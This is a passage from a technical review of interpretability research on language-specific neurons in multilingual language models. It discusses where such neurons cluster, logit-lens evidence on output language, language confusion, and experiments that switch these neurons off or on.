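| Raises French tokens | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |

If the late cluster exists to choose output tokens, its French neurons should fire when the model translates into French but not when it translates from French. Repeating the LAPE counts with every combination of input and output language would test this with fairly little compute.

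Wendler et al. and Dumas et al. used translation prompts that begin with several solved examples, so the prompts already contain words in the output language. A neuron that fires when the model translates into Chinese might be responding to those examples. An instruction in a third language, with no examples, would avoid this problem. Only the first token of the answer would be usable, because after that the model's input includes its own Chinese output.

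Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared the influence of input and output languages by applying the logit lens to three models across 54 translation tasks and tracking the probability of words in 13 languages. Being the output language made a significant difference to the probability of a language's words for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with only seven for being the input language. This supports a larger role for the output language, but the lens measures closeness to output tokens, so it is likely to detect the output language more easily. The comparison also does not identify which neurons are responsible.

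Trinley and colleagues did examine neurons in a second experiment, using code-mixed text. They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with translations into another language, then used average precision to select the feed-forward neurons in Aya-23-8B that best identified each language pair. The top neurons were mostly in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp peak in layer 31, the last, so the late cluster evidently persists when the input is mixed. But the score averages a neuron's activation over the whole text, and in a randomly mixed sentence the current word and the next one can each be in either language. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish neurons that detect the current word's language from neurons that help choose the next word's language.

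*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer with a simpler form of code-switching. It took sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, French features were less active on a French noun after a Spanish sentence than on the same noun alone. These features, which again are not neurons, therefore depend on more than the current token. They could be responding to the Spanish context, or they could reflect the next token, which will probably be Spanish again after a single French word. Measuring the features at the position just before the noun would help distinguish these explanations, especially if an instruction told the model which language the noun should be in.

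### The layer where the output language appears

The model can represent the output language many layers before the logit lens shows it. In LLaMA-2 7B, Dumas and colleagues could change the output language by patching at layer 12 of 32, while Wendler and colleagues found that the Chinese word's probability jumps only in the last five layers. The late layers apparently use information already present in the model to raise the scores of Chinese tokens.

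*Language Arithmetics* tracked this in more recent models, using six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. It decoded the output at every layer with the logit lens and identified the language with an automatic classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, tokens in the target language mostly emerge in layers 25 to 30, while English tokens begin to appear in the first layers and persist to the end. In Llama 3.1, the target-language tokens emerge around the peak of language-specific neurons at layers 27 and 28. The match is less clear in Mistral Nemo, which has 40 layers, so layer 25 is not especially close to its output.

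In the Aya Expanse models, by contrast, English is present in nearly all layers, but the target language is also weakly present throughout and peaks near the end. The entropy of the decoded languages starts high and falls in Aya Expanse, whereas in the other two models it starts low and rises from about layer 20. *Language Arithmetics* interprets the rise as a sign that the model settles on a language only in the final layers. I'm not sure that follows, because entropy would also rise if an early default to English gave way to a mixture of English and the target language, even if the information about the target was present much earlier.

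Aya Expanse has a late cluster of LAPE neurons like the other models, even though its target language is visible from the start. That early visibility may arise because Aya Expanse uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo use two separate ones. With a shared, or "tied", matrix, the lens compares an early vector with the embeddings it started from, so a French input token can score highly as an output token before the model has predicted anything. Since the questions and answers were in the same language, this would look like an early sign of the target language. Testing the model on translation prompts, where the input and output languages differ, would show whether it is one.

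### Answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes switch to a language the user didn't ask for, usually English, a fault known as language confusion. These errors help show what late neurons do because the input and output languages differ. If late neurons responded mainly to the input language, they should behave much the same whether the model answers an Arabic question in Arabic or English.

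Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. On a benchmark with 15 languages, the model wrote only 40% of its lines in the right language, compared with 98% for a version with additional multilingual training. The errors often depended on one token. When Nie and colleagues replaced the first token in the wrong language with the multilingual version's choice and let the original model continue, the share of lines in the right language rose to 73%.

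They then applied the tuned lens just before the switch, for Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the ten most likely tokens, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In the last few layers, tokens of the target language overtook the English ones in correct answers, while English stayed ahead in confused answers. The output of a tuned lens can depend on the language of the text used to fit it, but this wouldn't explain why correct and confused answers differ under the same lens.

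To find the neurons responsible, Nie and colleagues calculated how much each neuron raised the log probability of the wrong-language token:

importance = log p(token | x + aⱼdⱼ) − log p(token | x)

Here x is the residual vector just before the feed-forward block. The 300 most important neurons for each prompt were concentrated in the final layers. Part of this concentration may come from the measure, since it decodes each layer's vector as though it came from the last layer. An early neuron that caused the switch by affecting later layers would get a low score.

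A test on the model's output is more convincing. Nie and colleagues zeroed out the 100 neurons whose importance fell most after multilingual training. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, averaged over the 14 languages other than English. Chinese rose from 24% to 89%, but Korean only from 24% to 40%. Accuracy on a test of sentence understanding fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%. Removing the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the important ones instead had no effect on the average share of lines in the right language.

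This is good evidence that a small number of neurons can keep the output in English. But LAPE might not select the same neurons, because it selects them by how often they fire in each language, while Nie and colleagues chose theirs by their effect on wrong tokens. LAPE finds very few English neurons in the Llama 3 family, so it may well miss most of the neurons they chose.

### Is this just the decoding stage again?

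In the final layer, the vocabulary and decoding-stage accounts make nearly the same claim, because moving a vector from a shared space towards French means raising the scores of French tokens relative to the others. Both accounts predict that the output language determines which late neurons activate during translation, so translation prompts can't distinguish between them.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, tested the decoding stage at the level of neurons. At every layer of Llama 3 8B and two other 32-layer models, they averaged the vectors of sentences in each language. They then scored each neuron in layers 21 to 32 by how far its output moved a sentence's vector towards the average for that sentence's language. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the final layer. The top 100 in Llama 3 were also fairly language-specific. On a scale from 0 to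 1, the association between a neuron's activation and the target language was 0.40 for Japanese, 0.33 for Korean, 0.27 for Dutch and 0.19 for Italian.

Tezuka and Inoue also looked in layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move sentences towards the shared space. These were much less language-specific, at 0.16 for Japanese and 0.05 or less for the other three languages. Languages also shared more of them. The Jaccard similarity between Dutch and Italian was 0.75 for these neurons and 0.51 for the late ones. Tezuka and Inoue attribute this to the earlier neurons moving all languages towards the same space, while the late neurons move each language towards a different one. This would also explain why the late cluster is much more reliable than the early one. The main limitation is that they used sentences in one language at a time, so the late neurons could still be responding to the input.

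Of the two accounts, only the decoding account requires the languages to share a representation in the middle layers and then separate again. The vocabulary account predicts selective late neurons for any set of tokens that tend to occur together, such as years or programming keywords. The neurons in GPT-2 fit this prediction. They don't rule out a decoding stage, because an English model may also convert concepts into words, but they give less reason to assume a mechanism specific to languages.

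#### Shared scripts

Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The two versions should use largely different late neurons if those neurons choose tokens, but share most of them if they select a language. Verma and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for native and romanised text. This favours the explanation that late neurons choose tokens, especially since most LAPE neurons in the Llama 3 models are in the later layers.

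Tezuka and Inoue's overlap figures fit the vocabulary account less well. Japanese and Korean use different scripts, but their late neurons have a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for Japanese and Italian. The account could still explain this if some of these neurons mainly make English and other Latin-script tokens less likely, which would help both Japanese and Korean. The two languages' similar grammar is another possible reason.

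#### Tied and untied embeddings

In a tied model, the French component of an input token's embedding already points towards French output tokens. If nothing removes it, the model should need fewer late neurons than an untied model to continue a French text in French. The decoding-stage account doesn't predict this difference, because under it the vector reaches the late layers in a form shared across languages, whether or not the model is tied.

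Current evidence doesn't support the idea that tied models have a weaker late cluster. BLOOM ties its embeddings, and 99% of the LAPE entries in BLOOM 7B are in its last ten layers, a higher concentration than in the untied LLaMA-2 and Llama 3.1 models. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern of prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2, which is tied, and in Pythia, which isn't. These models differ in many other ways, so a fair test would require training the same model with and without tying.

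#### Where the cluster peaks

Arora and colleagues, and Tezuka and Inoue, found that measures based on a neuron's effect peak near the end of the model, as one might expect if late neurons mainly choose tokens. But the LAPE count of language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B peaks three or four layers earlier and then drops sharply. In LLaMA-2 70B, the hump of French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons comes about 20 layers before the output.

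Much of the drop in Llama 3.1 seems to depend on the score, since LAPE ignores the size and sign of a neuron's full activation. The hump in LLaMA-2 70B is harder to explain this way. Those neurons could be preparing a French or Spanish continuation for later layers to finish, which is closer to gradual decoding than to choosing tokens directly.

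## What happens when language-specific neurons are switched off or on

Switching off a language's neurons usually harms the model's performance in that language far more than switching off random neurons, and forcing them on often changes the output language. Most of these experiments change neurons in all layers at once, so they show that the neurons matter but not why they cluster where they do. The few experiments that separate early and late layers give some evidence that a late stage sets the output language. They also suggest that early layers matter for reading languages other than English, but some of that effect comes from layers where LAPE finds few language-specific neurons.

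### What a test of the layers has to show

Suppose the French neurons in the first layers help a model read French, and those in the last layers help it write French. One could then switch off each group separately while the model translates:

| French neurons switched off | French into Chinese | Chinese into French |
|---|---|---|
| In the first layers | Misreads the source | Little effect |
| In the last layers | Little effect | Writes poor French or another language |

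Both rows are needed because if either change made both directions worse, that would show that the neurons are important, but not that the two ends have different functions. A fair control would also switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, because an error in the first layers affects all the later ones. None of the studies discussed here ran this complete test.

### Switching neurons off in every layer

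Tang and colleagues switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. On Wikipedia text, this mainly raised the model's perplexity on the language whose neurons they had switched off. They also had GPT-4 rate LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the rating of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons changed no language's rating by more than 0.26. The effects were harder to separate for related languages. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the rating of French answers from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as switching off the French neurons did (to 2.50).

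In one example, with the Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, the model still answered a question about climbing Mount Everest, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. It had evidently understood the question, so the damage in this case was to its writing. The change from simplified to traditional characters also fits the idea that these neurons help to choose tokens. But a single example can't show how common this is or which layers cause it.

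*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* has the best control. The researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with their average on the other languages. This raised the model's loss on the target language, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, by 1.198 on average. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, with as many neurons in each layer as in the selected set, raised the loss by only 0.013. Changing the selected neurons therefore raised the loss about 92 times as much, multiplying perplexity by 3.3 instead of 1.01.

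Because the random neurons had the same distribution across layers, being in a late layer is evidently not enough to make a neuron important for a language. The factor of 92 may still be too high. A shift of two standard deviations can have little effect if a neuron's activation hardly varies or its output vector is short, and the control doesn't match the neurons on either property.

#### Zero is not always "off"

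The same study shows that the result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Setting 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 0.011, while setting them to their average activation on other languages raised it by 1.466. On English text, these neurons' average activations are already close to zero, so zeroing them changes little. Researchers who only zero neurons could wrongly conclude that English hardly depends on English-specific neurons.

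#### Damage to reading

The researchers also tested the effect on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test. Replacing a language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points, from 47% (guessing gives 25%). Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed.

This result does not quite fit a strict division in which early layers understand the input and late layers produce the output. A multiple-choice test requires little writing, yet fewer than one in ten of the neurons that this method selects in Llama 3.1 are in the first half of the network. Either those few early neurons are very important, or later ones also contribute to understanding. Replacing the early and late neurons separately would show which explanation is right.

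### Switching neurons on

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and Tang and colleagues tried to correct this in LLaMA-2 70B by raising the activation of the expected language's neurons to its average for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 87% to 99% for Chinese and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. GPT-4's ratings of the content also improved slightly for every language except Vietnamese.

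Kojima and colleagues gave the models only a start-of-text marker, so that no prompt would influence the output. They fixed the units selected for a language at their median values for that language and generated 100 texts. The table shows how many were in the target language, averaged over six languages. The "bottom" units are again those with lower outputs in the target language than in the others.

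| Model | Unchanged | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

Switching on a language can require lowering some units as well as raising others. In BLOOM 1.7B, fixing the top Chinese units produced Chinese in only 1% of texts, while fixing the bottom ones produced it in 89%. The method also worked for German and Japanese, which BLOOM's developers had not deliberately included in its training data.

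Their translation experiments are more relevant to the first and last layers, because the input was English and the output was supposed to be in another language. On one set of sentences, LLaMA-2 7B produced the target language at most 4% of the time when unchanged, and 58% to 77% of the time when the target language's units were held at fixed values. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to 21.5 for French and from 1.0 to 11.5 for Chinese. In BLOOM 1.7B, the share of German outputs rose from zero to 56% but the BLEU score stayed at 1.3, so getting a model to produce the right language is evidently easier than getting it to translate well.

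At least some of the selected units must influence the output language, because LLaMA-2 switched to French or Chinese when given English input. It could still read the English sentences, even though the intervention held all the target language's units at unusual values. This is most interesting for Chinese, whose top units in LLaMA-2 7B are skewed towards the first layers. But the experiment doesn't show whether those early units helped with the switch or were harmless.

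#### Forcing another language

*Language Arithmetics* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer six simple questions in a language other than the one used to ask them. For each neuron specific to the target language, the researchers added its average activation for that language to its current activation. In some runs, they also switched off the neurons for the question's language. The table shows the share of answers in the target language for runs that used the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.

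| Intervention | Target neurons on | Target neurons on, input-language neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average activation | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average activation | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add a vector that separates the target from the other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Switching off the input language's neurons added 10 to 14 points to the success rate for answering in another language. These neurons seem to keep the output in the input language, since switching them off shouldn't make it easier to answer in another language if they only helped the model read the question. This fits with LAPE finding most of them in the later layers of this model. However, the success rates depend only on an automatic language classifier, so a fluent but irrelevant answer would also count.

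The same study switched off the neurons of several widely used languages one after another while the model answered English questions. With only the English neurons off, a few answers switched to Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, most answers were in Russian. Switching off the English neurons may have had little effect partly because they are hard to find with LAPE.

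*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found a similar weakness when switching Llama 3.1 from English to other languages. Intervening on the 61 English neurons selected by LAPE produced the intended language only 1% of the time on average, compared with 75% for English neurons whose average activation on English was negative.

### Switching off one stage at a time

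Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the layout. They divided the 32 layers of two models into understanding, task-solving and generation layers, then set the language-specific neurons in one group to zero. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-2, the understanding layers were the first eight and the generation layers were the last two. In an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, they were the first six and the last three. These neurons include attention units, and the score used to select them doesn't compare languages.

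The first test was XQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Zhao and colleagues removed the German, Chinese or Spanish neurons and measured accuracy in that language and in English. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, calculated from the original scores.

| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
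|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding layers | −1.0 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Task-solving layers | −16.6 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| Generation layers | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Switching off language-specific neurons in the understanding layers left accuracy in English almost unchanged but lowered it in the other languages by 7 to 8 points, or about 14% of their original accuracy. Switching off random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that some neurons in the first quarter of the network matter more for reading other languages than for reading English.

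They are not the only neurons that matter for this task, though. In Mistral, switching off the task-solving neurons reduced performance in the other languages slightly more. In Vicuna, it reduced performance in those languages about twice as much, but performance in English fell just as badly.

#### Which early layers do the damage?

Zhao and colleagues chose the layer boundaries by trying several values on the Chinese version of XQuAD, then used the same data in the main test. They wanted a boundary that damaged performance in Chinese but spared English, so the Chinese result partly reflects how they chose it. The German and Spanish results are more independent of that choice, although they also come from XQuAD. Without Chinese, the average loss from switching off neurons in the understanding layers falls to about 6.4 points in both models.

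The trial runs are revealing because they show what happened when Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons in only the first four or six layers:

| Layers affected | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, Chinese | Mistral, English | Mistral, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| First 6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −9.4 |
| First 8 | +0.2 | −10.6 | −3.8 | −11.7 |

In Vicuna, removing neurons from the first six layers barely affected Chinese reading comprehension. Accuracy fell sharply only when neurons in layers 7 and 8 were removed too. But in LLaMA-2 7B, on which Vicuna is based, LAPE's early cluster is almost entirely in the first two layers, and layers 5 to 8 hold only 2% of the entries. The layers that mattered most for this task were therefore outside the cluster.

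The two methods select different units, so removing LAPE neurons from layers 1 and 2 might still have a large effect. Removing units from several layers at once can also do more damage than the separate effects combined. Still, these results are better evidence that an early reading stage exists than that the LAPE cluster performs it.

#### The generation layers

The study's evidence for the last layers is weak. Removing language-specific neurons from the generation layers lowered a standard measure of summary quality in languages other than English from 26.6 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral. English summaries did not get worse. This fits the prediction, but the drop is tiny compared with the effect of removing them from all layers, which reduced the score to below 0.4 in both models.

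The last two or three layers may be too narrow a group. Tang and colleagues' LAPE counts for LLaMA-2 7B peak in layers 23 to 27, which belong to the task-solving group in Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues also chose the number of generation layers on XQuAD, which requires much less writing than a summary. They did not test summaries with only the understanding neurons switched off, so we can't compare how the two ends affect writing.

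#### Attention and feed-forward units in the middle

Other tests removed the feed-forward units and the attention units in the task-solving layers separately. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, removing the feed-forward units lowered accuracy in languages other than English by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral, and in English by at most half a point. Removing the attention units lowered English accuracy by 24 points in Vicuna and 10 in Mistral, a larger drop than in the other languages.

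Zhao and colleagues take the losses in all languages as evidence that the models solve tasks in English, but the losses could also mean that many of these attention units aren't language-specific. When they removed Vicuna's "Spanish" attention units from the middle layers, Spanish accuracy fell from 44.3% to 25.0% and English accuracy from 57.8% to 20.4%. Removing units that every language needs would also lower accuracy in both languages. Zhao and colleagues checked for such general-purpose units, but they excluded the middle layers' attention units, so the check can't show which explanation is right.

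Zhao and colleagues counted about the same number of language-specific feed-forward neurons in every layer, which doesn't imply that these neurons are equally important in every layer. When they removed neurons from the two ends of Mistral, its accuracy on mathematics problems outside English was 18.1%. It was practically the same (18.3%) when they also removed the middle feed-forward neurons.

### Neurons that move text between languages

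Tezuka and Inoue call the neurons that move a sentence into or out of the shared space "transfer neurons". To score one, they took the vector r at a sentence's last token, just before the feed-forward block, and measured how much the neuron's output moved it towards a target C:

score = average over sentences of [cos(r + aⱼdⱼ, C) − cos(r, C)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity. If r is (3, 4), C is (1, 0) and the neuron adds (1, −1), the vector becomes (4, 3). The similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so this sentence contributes 0.2 to the score.

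For late transfer neurons, C is the centroid (average vector) of sentences in one language at that layer. For early transfer neurons, it is the average over English sentences and their translations into that language. Tezuka and Inoue chose the second average because they assumed English serves as the shared space. For each language, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B.

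The search for early transfer neurons covered only layers 1 to 20, and the search for late ones only layers 21 to 32, so the method guaranteed that one type would come before the other. Neurons could still appear anywhere within those ranges. The late neurons were concentrated in the final layer, which fits the explanation, but the early ones appeared in both the first and the middle layers. Scoring every layer for both kinds of movement would be a better test.

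Tezuka and Inoue also selected language-specific neurons directly, by how strongly their activations were associated with a language. The neurons with the strongest associations tended to be in the first and last layers, though Dutch and Italian had few in the first layers. This could be because these two languages are already close to English in the residual stream and need less conversion. Early neurons that detect tokens would also produce this difference, because Dutch and Italian share English's alphabet while Japanese and Korean do not.

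In Llama 3 8B, 56% to 64% of the late transfer neurons had at least a weak association with their language, compared with 30% to 43% of the early ones. Many late language-specific neurons probably help move text towards the output language, although Tezuka and Inoue didn't report how many neurons were on both the language-specific and transfer lists.

#### Removing the early transfer neurons

In the middle layers, translations of the same sentence are normally more similar to each other than unrelated sentences are. Setting the 1,000 early neurons to zero sharply reduced this difference, while zeroing random neurons in the same early layers had almost no effect. Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the early neurons map sentences into the shared space.

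Another possibility is that removing the neurons broke the model, especially Llama 3 8B. After the removal, the average vector for a language at layer 20 was almost unrelated to its normal value, with a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.06. Removing the neurons selected for a different language had much the same effect. The damage was milder in Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, where the similarity stayed above 0.8. A few neurons with very large outputs could have caused the collapse in Llama 3, and in that case random neurons would be a poor control.

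The effect on answers to factual questions is also hard to reconcile with conversion. The next table shows how much the removal changed the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer. The models had originally answered these questions reasonably well, with average scores between 0.64 and 0.73.

| Model | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
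| Llama 3 8B | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Scores fell more for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean in every model, even though Japanese and Korean start further from English and so should depend more on conversion. The score counts overlapping tokens, which may not be comparable between scripts, so the order of the languages is uncertain.

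On MMLU-ProX, a broader multiple-choice test, Mistral and Aya Expanse lost 8 to 11 percentage points in Japanese, Korean and French, and Llama 3 scored zero in all three languages. Tezuka and Inoue reported no English scores for either test. If English scores fell just as far, the neurons would be important for answering questions in general rather than for converting other languages.

The languages did not fully share one space even before Tezuka and Inoue switched off any neurons. When they projected sentence vectors from Llama 3 onto two dimensions, Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout the network, but Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it. Two dimensions show only part of the vectors' structure, but this is another reason to treat the shared space as a matter of degree.

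#### Removing the late transfer neurons

Removing the late neurons, by contrast, sometimes made the models give a coherent and relevant answer in the wrong language. Llama 3 replied in English to a Japanese request for an email apologising for a missed deadline. Aya Expanse answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese, and mixed Japanese into an answer to a Korean question.

These answers are consistent with the model understanding the question but failing to put its answer into the right language. Tezuka and Inoue did not describe similar language switches after removing the early neurons. Instead, the model mostly produced repetitive, fragmented or meaningless text. These results resemble the predicted difference between the first and last layers.

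The evidence is still informal. Tezuka and Inoue judged 50 answers per language themselves, using machine translation for languages they didn't know well, and didn't report how many switches they saw. Many of Llama 3's answers were gibberish after either removal.

The late neurons also affected their own language more than others. When the Japanese neurons were removed, the average Japanese vector in Llama 3's final layer had a similarity of 0.39 to its normal value, compared with 0.52 when the Korean neurons were removed and 0.78 when the Dutch ones were. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that removing 100 neurons from Llama 3 could correct many answers given in the wrong language.

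### Fine-tuning the neurons

If language-specific neurons hold much of a model's ability in a language, training only those neurons should improve that ability. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the base version of Mistral 7B with 400 Wikipedia documents in each language. The average score over four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 in Vietnamese and from 25.6 to 28.5 in Thai, while training the same number of random neurons brought no improvement.

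English rose from 41.1 to 44.6, even though none of these training documents were in English. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the languages have separate neurons. But English gained more than any of the four languages they trained in this experiment, which suggests that at least some of the neurons have a more general function. Random neurons are also a weak comparison, since the selection method favours neurons with large effects. A fairer comparison would be to train equally influential neurons chosen without regard to language.

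In *Language-specific neurons do not facilitate cross-lingual transfer* (2025), Mondal and colleagues tested whether changing or fine-tuning these neurons helped a model transfer a task to other languages. They found little benefit for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who trained on ordinary text in the language they wanted to improve.

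*Language Arithmetics* reports more positive results than Mondal and colleagues on the same kinds of tasks. Adding a language's average activations mostly had neutral effects or produced modest gains of up to 10% to 20%, usually when the neurons belonged to the language of the task or a related one. The paper attributes the difference to its wider range of languages, its use of addition instead of replacement, and its lack of task-specific training.

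That reply shows that a gentler intervention can help, but it doesn't address the other part of the objection, the negative result on fine-tuning, because the researchers did no fine-tuning. Some of the gains also depended little on the target language. Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any language, possibly because many of those neurons have several functions.
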